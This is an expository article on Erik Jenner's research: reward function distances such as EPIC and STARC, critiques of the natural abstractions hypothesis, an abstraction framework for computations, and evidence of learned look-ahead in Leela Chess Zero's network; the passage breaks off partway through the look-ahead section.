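# Erik Jenner on natural abstractions, reward function distances and learned look-ahead

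## Who is Erik Jenner, and how did he propose to compare reward functions?

Erik Jenner is an AI safety researcher. His early papers concern the mathematics of reward functions, the numerical objectives used to train AI agents. His later ones concern what happens inside trained networks and how people might monitor it. According to the Future of Life Institute's biography, *Erik Jenner*, he studied physics at the University of Heidelberg and then took a master's in artificial intelligence at the University of Amsterdam. There he and Maurice Weiler wrote *Steerable Partial Differential Operators for Equivariant Neural Networks*, which identifies the differential operators that can serve as layers in an equivariant network, one whose output rotates or shifts along with its input. He also worked on reward learning with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley,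 and became a PhD student at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, CHAI's founder. He joined Google DeepMind in February 2025, according to *Erik Jenner*, a profile by MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. He is a research scientist on its AGI Safety & Alignment team and focuses on AI control, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm even if their aims are bad. Nearly all his papers have co-authors, and other people led some of the best known.

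A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each step an agent takes, so that a higher total means better behaviour. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with a high total. Few people could write down a reward function for "be a helpful assistant", so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge samples of behaviour, and the developers fit a reward function to those judgements, then train the model to score well on it. The judges may see only part of what happened, a problem Jenner later worked on. His later work, unlike the theory of reward functions, also relies heavily on *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input.

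RLHF gives a developer a learned reward function, but no obvious way to tell how far it is from the one people had in mind. Developers usually check by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explained in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* why this can mislead. Suppose a user prefers outcome X to Y and Y to Z, but the learned reward ranks them X, Z, Y. The agent goes to X, as the user wants, but where X is out of reach it goes to Z, the user's least favourite. Training is also expensive, and a bad policy could be the fault of either the reward or the training. It would be better to compare the two reward functions directly.

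### Why subtraction misleads

One way to compare two reward functions directly is to subtract the values of one from those of the other. Consider an example world with two states, A and B, in which the agent chooses at each step where to be next. The original reward is 1 for every step that ends in B and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for nine tenths as much. *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where the *potential* Φ is any function that gives each state a number. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10, the rewards change as follows.

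| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A→B | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 10 |
| B→A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |
| B→B | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |

The best policy under the shaped reward is still to go to B and stay there, even though staying in B now gives a reward of 0. Shaping changes the discounted total only by −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't control. Starting from A, shaping adds 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0 over a round trip to B and back, and it also adds 0 if the agent goes to B and stays there forever. Starting from B, it adds −10 over every endless route, whether the agent stays put or leaves at once.

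The guarantee applies to whole runs, and people sometimes overstate it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against saying that a cycle earns no shaping reward, because single steps in the cycle can earn large ones. In the example, a round trip starting from B adds −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9. In tasks that end, the potential also needs a fixed value, usually zero, at the final states.

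The straight-line distance between the original and shaped columns, which is the square root of the summed squared differences, is about 13.5. The distance between the original reward and its exact negative, under which the agent should avoid B, is about 2.8. By this measure, the reward for the opposite task is nearly five times closer to the original than the shaped reward for the same task.

In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) used an analogy with physics to explain why shaping is harmless and whether anything else is. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal model of states, actions and rewards.) They treated states as points and possible steps as arrows between them, and defined the *gradient* of a potential Φ as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping term. The discounted total along a path then corresponds to a line integral. Physicists call a gravitational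 field conservative because the energy needed to move through it depends only on the end points. Similarly, Jenner and his co-authors call a reward function conservative if all infinite paths from the same start earn the same discounted total, and they proved that the conservative rewards are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials.

Their main theorem extends a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who showed that potential shaping is the only term one can add to any reward function without ever changing the best policies. The 1999 proof assumed complete ignorance of the environment, so that any state might lead to any other. But someone building a robot for a grid of rooms, for example, knows that the robot cannot teleport, even if they don't know where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential shaping is still the only safe addition when such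 knowledge rules out many environments, provided the graph of possible steps has "distinguishing actions". This means that wherever a state might lead to two different successors, there are two different actions that could lead to them, one for each. Intuitively, if two paths earned different bonuses, some environment would let the agent choose between them, and there the bonus could change the choice. The result is purely theoretical, and it justifies concentrating on shaping and scale when comparing rewards across uncertain environments.

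### EPIC, DARD and what was wrong with them

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed, first rewrites each reward in a canonical form, in which any two rewards that differ by shaping become identical:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, T) − R(s, U, T) − γR(S, U, T)]

Here S and T are states and U is an action, all drawn independently at random, and E is the average over the draws. If shaping raises Φ(s), it lowers the reward for this step and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The term in s′ cancels the effect of Φ(s′) in the same way, and the last term recentres all the values. In the two-state example, with both states equally likely, the original and shaped columns both become −0.5 for each step to A and +0.5 for each step to B.

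EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of steps and converts it to the *Pearson distance*, √((1 − ρ)/2). Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change this distance. Equivalent rewards score 0, opposite rewards 1 and uncorrelated rewards about 0.71. Gleave and colleagues also proved a bound on *regret*, the reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. If an agent follows the best policy for reward 2, its regret under reward 1 is at most 16K‖R₁‖(1 − γ)⁻¹ times the EPIC distance. ‖R₁‖ is the overall size of reward 1, and K is larger when the sample poorly covers the steps taken by the best policy for each reward.

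The random draws can pair states even when the environment allows no step between them. A learned reward function was not trained on such impossible steps, so its values there may be meaningless. A second distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, 2022), therefore draws each successor state from a model of the environment.

In *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances* (2022), Jenner, Skalse and Gleave criticised both distances for being ad hoc, for accounting for only some of the transformations that leave a task unchanged, and for suffering from "serious pathologies" in some settings. They proposed a general class of distances, with EPIC as a special case, so that researchers could choose a distance on principle.

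Two related papers that Jenner co-wrote identify specific faults in earlier methods. One of them, *Calculus on MDPs*, argues that EPIC's use of impossible steps can produce unreasonably large distances, that DARD still relies on some steps outside the data, and that DARD's rewriting can turn a reward into one that is no longer equivalent to it. It instead proposes the *divergence-free* representative. The divergence at a state is the weighted reward on outgoing steps minus the discounted weighted reward on incoming ones. Every reward function splits in exactly one way into a part with zero divergence everywhere and a shaping term, and the method keeps only the first part. That part is the smallest member of its equivalence class, by the same straight-line measure as above, and calculating it uses only steps that can happen.

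### STARC

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) was a successor to the general framework (Skalse, Motwani et al., 2023). Joar Skalse led the work, with Jenner and Gleave among the co-authors, and the machine learning conference ICLR published it in 2024.

STARC removes a source of harmless difference that EPIC and DARD leave in. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of each of two outcomes. Paying 2 for one outcome and 0 for the other is worth the same, on average, as paying 1 for either. The paper calls such a change *S′-redistribution*. In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. A STARC distance strips these away and measures what is left:

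1. Canonicalise. A linear function maps all rewards that differ by shaping or redistribution to one representative. The most practical version, Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL), fixes any policy π, estimates the value V(s) of each state (the discounted reward to expect from there under π), and replaces each reward by the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the successors S′ that the environment produces.
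2. Normalise. Divide the result by its size, so that scale drops out. A reward that has become zero everywhere stays as it is.
3. Measure. Take the distance between the two results, for instance the straight-line one.

VAL gives the same ±0.5 as EPIC in the two-state example when π is uniformly random. The two differ when transitions are random, or when the reward function has odd values on impossible transitions.

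What the authors proved about this recipe is stronger than anything known for EPIC. Write J₁(π) for the expected total of policy π under reward 1, and J₂(π) for the same under reward 2. Suppose someone moves from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that reward 2 rates at least as highly. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

for some constant U. The loss is thus at most a fixed multiple of the distance, as a share of everything there was to win or lose. This holds for any such pair of policies, including the half-trained ones that real training produces. There is a matching lower bound: for any two rewards, some such move costs at least a constant L times the same product. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Any two distances with both properties also agree up to constant factors, from which Skalse and colleagues concluded that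 they had given essentially a complete answer to how one should measure the distance between rewards.

EPIC has neither property in this sense. Its upper bound uses the size of the reward function, whereas STARC's uses the gap between the best and worst attainable totals, which can be tiny even when the reward function is huge. If the best and worst policies differ by one point, a loss of 0.9 is nearly the worst possible, but it looks negligible beside reward entries in the thousands. EPIC also lacks the lower bound, because some pairs of rewards order all policies identically in every environment and still have a positive EPIC distance. DARD fails too. Skalse and colleagues took three states in a ring and two rewards that are zero on every possible step and differ only on impossible ones. The tasks are identical, but the DARD distance is above zero.

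Gleave and colleagues had in effect answered this criticism of EPIC in advance. No distance can give a lower bound on regret in *all* environments, because if the agent's actions have no effect, every policy does equally well and regret is always zero. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the environment. EPIC was built to apply to environments nobody has seen yet, which may be what someone needs if they train a reward in a simulator and use it elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues answer that one can use the dynamics of the new environment, or merely sample from it, which is a fair answer when the new environment is available.

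The experiments favour STARC by a clear but moderate margin. They used random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, compared 49,152 pairs of rewards, and tested how well each of 223 measures correlated with regret. With the straight-line norm throughout, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL. A different choice of norm (summing absolute values) raised VAL to 0.873, and one poor choice lowered EPIC's canonical form to 0.052. So choices that are "equal up to constant factors" can still perform quite differently in practice, and the theory does not identify the best one.

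They also tried a continuous task, Reacher, in which a simulated arm reaches for a target. The estimated distances from the true reward were in the right order: 0.90 for a shaped copy, 1.26 for a reward with a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated one. But the shaped copy should have scored 0 and the negated reward 2. Sampling noise pushes the estimates towards the middle of the scale, so one can trust them to rank rewards but not to confirm that any reward is close to the true one.

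### Reading a reward without a true one to compare it with

All these distances require a second reward function, ideally the true one, which nobody has outside benchmarks. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) therefore proposes inspecting the learned reward directly. Since shaping never changes the best policies, one can inspect the simplest reward in its equivalence class instead.

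Their method uses gradient descent to train a potential Φ to make the shaped reward as simple as possible, then plots the result. They used two notions of simplicity. *Sparsity* favours rewards close to zero on most steps, so a reader only has to look at the exceptions. *Smoothness* favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. The learned reward can be a black box, because the method uses only its output values.

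Preprocessing worked very well on hand-made rewards. In a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 on a single goal square, the authors obscured the goal with several kinds of shaping, one of them random. Preprocessing recovered something close to the original reward each time, and it did nearly as well with a reward for following a diagonal path. It worked less well on rewards learned from data. When the authors trained reward models in the same grids on artificial preference comparisons, preprocessing made the goal somewhat more visible, but the plots stayed noisy. For models trained on demonstrations, shaping could not close the gap between the learned and original rewards at all. In mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, the preprocessed curves were clearly simpler but still noisy.

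Jenner and Gleave infer that the noise left in a learned reward is probably real error, because in mountain car the same procedure turned shaped versions of the true reward into simple, noise-free curves. That inference seems sound. But to support the claim that the results are "easier to understand", they only inspected plots from toy problems themselves, and didn't test whether other people spot faults more often. They also noted that shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn without changing its best policy, so an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the simplified equivalent.

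### Later use and criticism

STARC's main use has been in theory. In *STARC* (2025), a summary of the paper for a wider audience, Skalse explained that one purpose of STARC was to study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. This requires an assumption about how people act on what they want, and that assumption is always somewhat wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found that very mild errors in the assumption can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on the same upper and lower bounds.

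Applied researchers have kept to EPIC. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) uses it as a training objective rather than a measure, and *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports lower EPIC distances to the true reward after fine-tuning models that judge images. Both studies had a true reward available, and the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes all such distances as methods for that setting.

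Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) took the criticism about missing data further in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable steps, but an agent that moves one square at a time can take fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's and DARD's averages become unreliable when the sample lacks most of the steps they require. They also objected that STARC requires estimating state values, a long iterative computation of the kind that comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid. This objection is partly fair, although evaluating one fixed policy usually takes less computation than finding the best one. Their own distance, SRRD, adds more averaging terms to cope with sparse samples, and in their tests it was better at recognising rewards that came from the same agent. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) instead uses the Trajectory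 Alignment Coefficient, which needs no true reward and measures how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours agrees with a human's.

The least favourable result for reward distances came in October 2026, from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. The paper compares systems in which a language model writes reward code, trains a policy on it, looks at the outcome and revises the code. An appendix reports the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own. On ten robot-arm tasks the distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, so the models wrote broadly sensible rewards. But the average distance rose slightly over five rounds, and closeness to the benchmark's reward did not predict the trained policy's score. The rank correlation was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on a set of simulated-movement tasks.

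This is consistent with the regret bounds. EPIC's bound concerns optimal policies, and these modest training runs often fell well short of optimal. The robot-arm score also counted completed tasks instead of summing the benchmark's reward, and the candidates were all fairly close to the target, which left little variation to correlate. But the result does limit what a practitioner can expect from these distances. Among rewards that are all roughly right, the easiest to learn from may train the best policy, and every distance in this family discards that property by design when it removes shaping.

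## What did Jenner and his co-authors find missing in the natural abstractions hypothesis?

The theory of reward functions starts from a list of states, such as the squares of a grid, but nobody supplies that list outside toy problems. People care about apples, music and their families rather than the positions of atoms, so describing precisely what someone values also requires describing these higher-level things. An *abstraction* here is a summary of a complicated system that keeps what is useful for certain predictions and leaves out the rest. For example, an engineer can describe a chip by the voltages at various points and ignore the individual electrons.

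John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, spent several years developing the hypothesis that good abstractions are *natural*, meaning that many different minds or learning systems would arrive at them. For example, one observer of a rotating gear may track its rotational velocity and another its temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom. Wentworth explains that an observer can work out the rotational velocity from any small patch of the gear, using the average velocity of the patch's atoms and the patch's distance from the axis, but can't work out a single atom's motion from a distant patch because noise has wiped out that information.

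If the hypothesis holds for AI systems, they will have internal representations of many human concepts, which researchers could hope to find and use. In an especially fortunate case, these concepts would include human values. If the hypothesis fails, researchers may have to put more effort into making AI systems use human concepts.

### Two hypotheses and their parts

Wentworth had published the idea in many posts, mostly with informal proofs, and readers could easily confuse theorems with conjectures. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) summarised the programme, formalised parts of it and criticised it. Jenner wrote most of the post and devised its breakdown into claims, while Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan wrote the formal proofs. They checked their understanding with Wentworth before publishing.

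Jenner and his co-authors separated two ideas that people had often treated as one. The *Universality Hypothesis* is that most cognitive systems learn and use similar abstractions. The *Redundant Information Hypothesis* is that natural abstractions are functions of information that can be recovered from many parts of a system. Minds could converge on the same concepts even if those concepts were not functions of redundant information.

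Each hypothesis contains narrower claims, and three matter most for the critique. The discreteness claim (1b in the post) is that most systems use a set of roughly separate concepts, such as the gear's velocity ω and temperature T. An observer could in principle track some mixture ω^α·T^β instead, and varying α and β gives an endless continuum of slightly different concepts. The redundancy claim (2a) is that every natural abstraction is a function of redundant information. Not every such function is a natural abstraction, since the mixtures are just as redundant as velocity and temperature. The third claim (2c) is that most information in our universe is not redundant. Without it, the redundancy claim would exclude very little.

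### What the theorems prove

The best-known result is the *Telephone theorem*, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let X₀ be the state of the gear and X₁, X₂ and so on be ever more distant layers of its surroundings, each affected by the gear only through the layer before. For each layer, take as a summary everything it reveals about the gear, which is the probability distribution over X₀ given that layer. The theorem is that these summaries settle down to a limit:

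f_t(X_t) = P(X₀ | X_t) → f_∞ as t → ∞

This happens because each step can only lose information about X₀, and the amount left can't fall below zero, so the losses must shrink toward zero. Distant layers pass on the remaining information almost perfectly. The limit f_∞ is a candidate for the natural abstraction of the gear.

Chan gave this theorem a full formal proof. Lang also formally proved a generalised version of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, except for some regularity conditions. Roughly, if a low-dimensional summary of a sparsely connected system contains all the system's information about its parameters, then most of the system's probability distribution has a convenient mathematical form called the exponential family. Wentworth had hoped to connect this theorem to redundancy, but he told Jenner and his co-authors that his proof of the connection had failed and that he thought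 the claim was 80% likely to be false.

The results about redundancy remained sketches. Wentworth had defined redundant information by *resampling*, which means picking one variable, redrawing it at random given the current values of all the others, and repeating this many times. Information about the original values that survives must have been present in more than one place. He had also proposed *minimal latents*. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes, and a minimal latent is the smallest one that makes all parts of the system independent of each other once its value is known. There were arguments that minimal latents and the limits in the Telephone theorem are both functions of redundant information, but Chan, Lang and Jenner could not yet prove this.

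### The objections and Wentworth's replies

Information theory measures what one variable reveals about another in principle, no matter how long the calculation would take. Jenner and his co-authors give the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling function f that a computer can apply quickly but can't feasibly undo. If one system stores X and another stores f(X), they hold the same information, but nobody can feasibly work out X from f(X). By any purely informational standard, the two systems have the same abstraction. The practical hope is that people will recognise an AI's concepts, and that hope can't be stated in a theory that ignores how information is encoded. Wentworth agreed completely in the comments and said that this had been his main work for the past month.

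He did dispute the objection that every definition depends on how one first divides the system into variables. For example, if two quantities X₁ and X₂ are jointly Gaussian, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8, they share −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.74 bits of information. The same system can be described by the sum X₁ + X₂ and the difference X₁ − X₂. Their covariance is 1 − 1 = 0, and because they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent and share no information. The redundancy has disappeared even though either pair determines the other. Chan, Lang and Jenner made the point with two particles, which physicists describe sometimes by their positions and sometimes by their centre of mass and separation.

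Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred way to divide a system into variables. Causes act locally, so it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of spacetime, and redescribing things within a patch doesn't affect the abstraction. Jenner was "tentatively skeptical". He thought it perfectly reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, even though this mixes all of them. He also pointed out that a long series of overlapping local changes adds up to a change that isn't local. A physicist in the same discussion partly supported Wentworth, because researchers who try to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction have the same problem, and several of them also resort to spatial locality. Locality is therefore a reasonable answer for physical systems, but it is less helpful inside a layer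 of a neural network, where no activation is obviously nearer to one neighbour than to another.

The theorems also describe infinite limits, while most useful abstractions exist at moderate distances. The gear's rotational velocity matters to someone a few feet away, but it is lost in noise in another galaxy, and no trace of it remains by the heat death of the universe. Wentworth agreed again and defended his informal style on these grounds, saying he had not wanted to write full proofs before he knew the right way to handle finite approximations. Jenner sympathised, but he expected most of the work to be turning the ideas into non-trivial finite statements, whereas Wentworth's writing suggested that much of the theory was already done. Wentworth conceded that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected.

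I think the most damaging objection is that the theorems didn't support the main claims.

No theorem showed that different systems learn the same abstractions. No theorem showed that abstractions are discrete either, because the mathematics defined all the redundant information together, without dividing it into separate concepts. There was also no proof that the redundant part is small, though Wentworth had once called the claim of low-dimensional summaries "basically proven". Wentworth accepted this and said he had been "a bit overexcited at the time". He had assumed from experience with physics that few quantities would be exactly conserved, which he now thought was arguably false in general.

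The remaining criticisms were about method. Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical, but almost two years after he announced a project to test it, there had been no major experiments. Machine learning researchers were already gathering evidence, with mixed results. Separately trained image networks often develop similar features, but Chan, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda had found that networks with the same architecture and the same order of training data can still learn different representations. Jenner and his co-authors also wanted more precise claims, because a single counterexample can refute a precise claim, while a vague one has to be refuted under every possible reading.

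Wentworth answered that he was trying to find the truth quickly, not to build a defensible case, and that academia rewards proofs and experiments that look solid but teach little. He had run some simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits. Jenner admitted that he had done things in his own papers purely to make them defensible, but still thought that more precision would help Wentworth reach true results sooner. He also warned that people can fail in the opposite way, by thinking constantly about important problems and never producing anything that others can use.

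Wentworth and the three authors also disagreed about interpretability. Wentworth thought that reverse-engineering a network into something like pseudocode leaves out the main problem, finding what its internal parts correspond to in the world. The three authors replied that the two tasks go together, because people usually understand a network's inputs, so learning how it transforms them helps to test what its activations mean. Wentworth objected that a neural network is already a circuit with known inputs, so if knowing the circuit and its inputs were enough, there would be no problem to solve. Jenner agreed that the successes so far involved small, simple circuits.

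Despite these criticisms, Chan, Lang and Jenner endorsed much of the programme. They thought that whether the Universality Hypothesis is true was crucial to how hard alignment will be, and that abstractions were an important research direction. They doubted that a theory of abstraction would speed up alignment research as a whole, or that it had to come before other alignment work. They noted that measure theory underlies probability theory, but people can do a lot of useful probability without it.

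Jenner later reviewed the post. He stood by the critiques and was proud of the breakdown into claims, but was less sure that the post had been useful, mainly because people now discussed natural abstractions much less. He suggested that this was because Wentworth was writing less about the subject and no longer mentoring at MATS, and because newer fields such as AI control had drawn attention away. He also regretted that he and his co-authors had not stated their core disagreement more clearly. The two sides had seemed close in the comments, but he still found Wentworth's writing "wildly more optimistic" than his own views. They had written the post partly because some junior researchers had too rosy a picture of the programme's progress, and a plain overall verdict may have been more useful to those researchers than a long list of separate gaps.

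### Which gaps later work closed

The field remains small: Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on it. But the theory is in better shape than in 2023. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and call a latent *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once the latent's value is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
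- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas is approximately natural for two well-separated chunks of it, because either chunk is enough to determine the temperature and, given the temperature, the detailed states of the chunks are unrelated.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can guarantee her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, exactly when hers is natural. All information shared by X₁ and X₂ must pass through Bob's latent. If Alice's latent is redundant, it is part of that shared information, so Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, and Alice's latent can be a function of each only if it is redundant.

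These results allow for finite errors, which largely answers the objection about infinite limits. In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches usually have the same majority, so someone who sees only the second has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias has at most twice that uncertainty, about 0.12 bits.

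The objection about encoding still applies. If Bob stores a scrambled version of Alice's latent, his version still satisfies mediation and hers is still a function of it, but nobody can feasibly compute that function. The choice of variables also remains a problem, because the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on how to split the world into X₁ and X₂. In the Gaussian example, this choice determines whether an exact natural latent exists. The sum and difference of X₁ and X₂ are independent, so a constant is a trivial natural latent for them. The original X₁ and X₂ have no exact natural latent, because a constant doesn't explain their correlation and no quantity that varies can be determined exactly from each of them alone.

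The theorem also doesn't require abstractions to be small. If X₂ is a perfect copy of X₁, the natural latent is the whole of X₁, however large. On universality, Wentworth and Lorell argue only that systems with limited bandwidth should often come to represent natural latents. This is plausible, but it isn't a theorem about learning. The assumption of equal predictions is also hard to satisfy when one agent is a human and the other is an AI that knows much more.

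*Condensation*, a theory by Sam Eisenstat, has done more to explain discreteness. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) illustrates the theory with an information desk where visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so it is better to keep those in a shared notebook than to copy them into both. Keeping the amount of text low for every set of questions therefore divides knowledge into separate pieces, which the 2023 mathematics never did. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly optimal ways of organising the same material must approximately correspond, and the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result.

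The correspondence has limits. Demski notes that condensation ignores how much computation is required, and that some data can't be organised in a nearly optimal way. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, describes stronger conditions under which the pieces should match one to one, but the example, in which observations combine rolls of several biased dice, is somewhat artificial by Eisenstat's own account. A random walk doesn't give such a match. One can summarise it by its position near the middle, then near the middle of each half, and so on, but someone else may choose slightly different points and get an equally good summary. Each variable in one summary is then roughly determined by a few variables in the other, with no exact counterpart. The two summaries do agree, but in a way that is closer to the blending of concepts that the discreteness claim was meant to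 exclude.

### Abstracting a computation

In *Research agenda*, Jenner (2023) proposed developing his own theory of abstraction for computations, such as the algorithm inside a neural network, rather than for physical systems. Wentworth's account relies on noise to wipe out details over a distance, but a fully known, deterministic program has no noise. Jenner's proposal therefore uses no probabilities, at least in its first version.

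A computation, in this framework, has a set of possible memory states and a rule s that takes each state m to the next. An abstraction is a function f that maps each state to a simpler one. It counts as consistent if there is also a simpler rule s′ such that, for every state m,

f(s(m)) = s′(f(m))

An abstraction is consistent if running a step and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then running the simpler step. For a program that adds 3 to a number at each step, "odd or even" is consistent because each step switches one to the other. "Greater than 10 or not" is inconsistent. Both 2 and 8 fall under "not", but the next step takes 2 to 5 and 8 to 11, so no rule could predict the next answer from the current one.

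One of Jenner's examples shows how an abstraction can capture a computation's method as well as its result. A circuit can check whether all its inputs are 1 with a tree of AND gates. At each stage, some values have yet to be used, and the abstraction reduces the circuit's state to a single bit that is 1 if all those values are 1. This bit never changes in a tree of AND gates, whatever the tree's shape. But it can change in a circuit that computes the same answer by a different algorithm, using NOT and OR gates. If the inputs are 1 and 1, the first NOT gate turns one of them into a 0, and the bit becomes 0.

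Consistency alone is not enough, because the whole computation is a consistent abstraction of itself, and so is a summary with a single state that records nothing. Jenner therefore also required an abstraction to be as small as possible and useful for predicting whatever one cares about, and acknowledged that much of the difficulty lay in those two requirements. The framework also could not yet merge several steps into one, and it did not address how to represent an abstraction so that people can understand it. The last gap resembles the encoding objection that he and his co-authors raised against Wentworth.

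Jenner hoped that the theory would help to automate interpretability, or to detect when a model uses an unusual mechanism to produce its output. The second use would not require a human to understand the abstractions. He suggested that, after some simpler experiments, the theory could be tested by compiling a known program into a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, and seeing whether an algorithm could recover the program's structure. One commenter objected that nearly all abstractions are leaky, so a theory of exact ones would leave out most of the work. Jenner agreed that they are leaky, but thought it reasonable to study the exact case first as long as the insights carried over to the approximate case, which he said he had begun to study.

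The agenda contained no theorems or experiments. Jenner later added a note that there is always a unique smallest abstraction that preserves a given piece of information about the output, which answered one of the agenda's open questions. He didn't consider this important progress, since in practice the smallest exactly consistent abstraction may often be the entire computation. He had also written that he might converge on anomaly detection, which became one of his later subjects. One of the agenda's examples was an imaginary chess network, with one module that proposes moves and another that evaluates positions. His later work on a real chess network was a practical attempt at that kind of high-level explanation.

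## Does a chess network look ahead, or does it recognise patterns?

The real network belongs to Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine. Leela normally pairs its neural network with a tree search, a separate procedure that explores many continuations before the engine moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. In a single pass, the network turns a position into a probability for every legal move, and playing this way it has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. Human players and hand-written engines have to work out future moves to play that well. Jenner and his colleagues wanted to know whether the network does too, or whether it relies on rules of thumb about what good moves look like.

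Jenner and his co-authors claimed to have found *look-ahead*, which means representing specific future moves and using them to choose the present one. They didn't test for *search*, which also requires comparing several possible lines of future moves.

### The puzzles

Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers. It keeps a set of activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model keeps one for each word or piece of a word. The final score of a move depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, the move's *target*. Jenner and his coauthors guessed that the network would also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve, so they knew where to look.

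In their main example, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then goes from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, the square h4 should matter while the network is still choosing the knight move.

Many positions can be played well without look-ahead, so the researchers had to find ones where it was likely. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. They removed every puzzle that a smaller and weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough there. They also removed those that Leela itself got wrong, since they wouldn't have known which future moves to look for. That left 22,500 puzzles. The filter favoured sacrifices like the one in the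 example. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before. The results are weaker in the puzzles where the reply lands elsewhere.

### Three lines of evidence

*Activation patching* replaces some of a network's activations with those from a run on an altered input, to measure how much the output depends on them. Jenner and colleagues altered each board by a single square or piece. They generated many such alterations at random and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's output. They then ran Leela on the original board and inserted activations from the altered board, one square in one layer at a time.

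In the example, the altered square, h6, matters most in the early layers because nothing else in the input has changed. In the late layers, g6 matters most because the final score of the knight move depends on it. In the middle layers, h4 matters most, and this is a square the rook will only move to later.

This pattern holds across the puzzles. Patching the third move's target in layer 10 cut the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. (The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so this is enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%.) The altered square and the two targets leave 61 other squares, and patching even the most influential of these in each puzzle cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%. The square of the opponent's reply had no similar importance of its own. The authors weren't sure why, but suggested that the replies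 in these puzzles may be obvious.

Information on h4 also has to reach g6 to affect the knight move. In a transformer, *attention heads* move information between positions, and each head has a weight for every pair of squares. Co-author Vasil Georgiev noticed head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) and conjectured that it carries information from the third move's target square back to the first move's target square. Setting the head's weight for that pair of squares to zero cut the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting its other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

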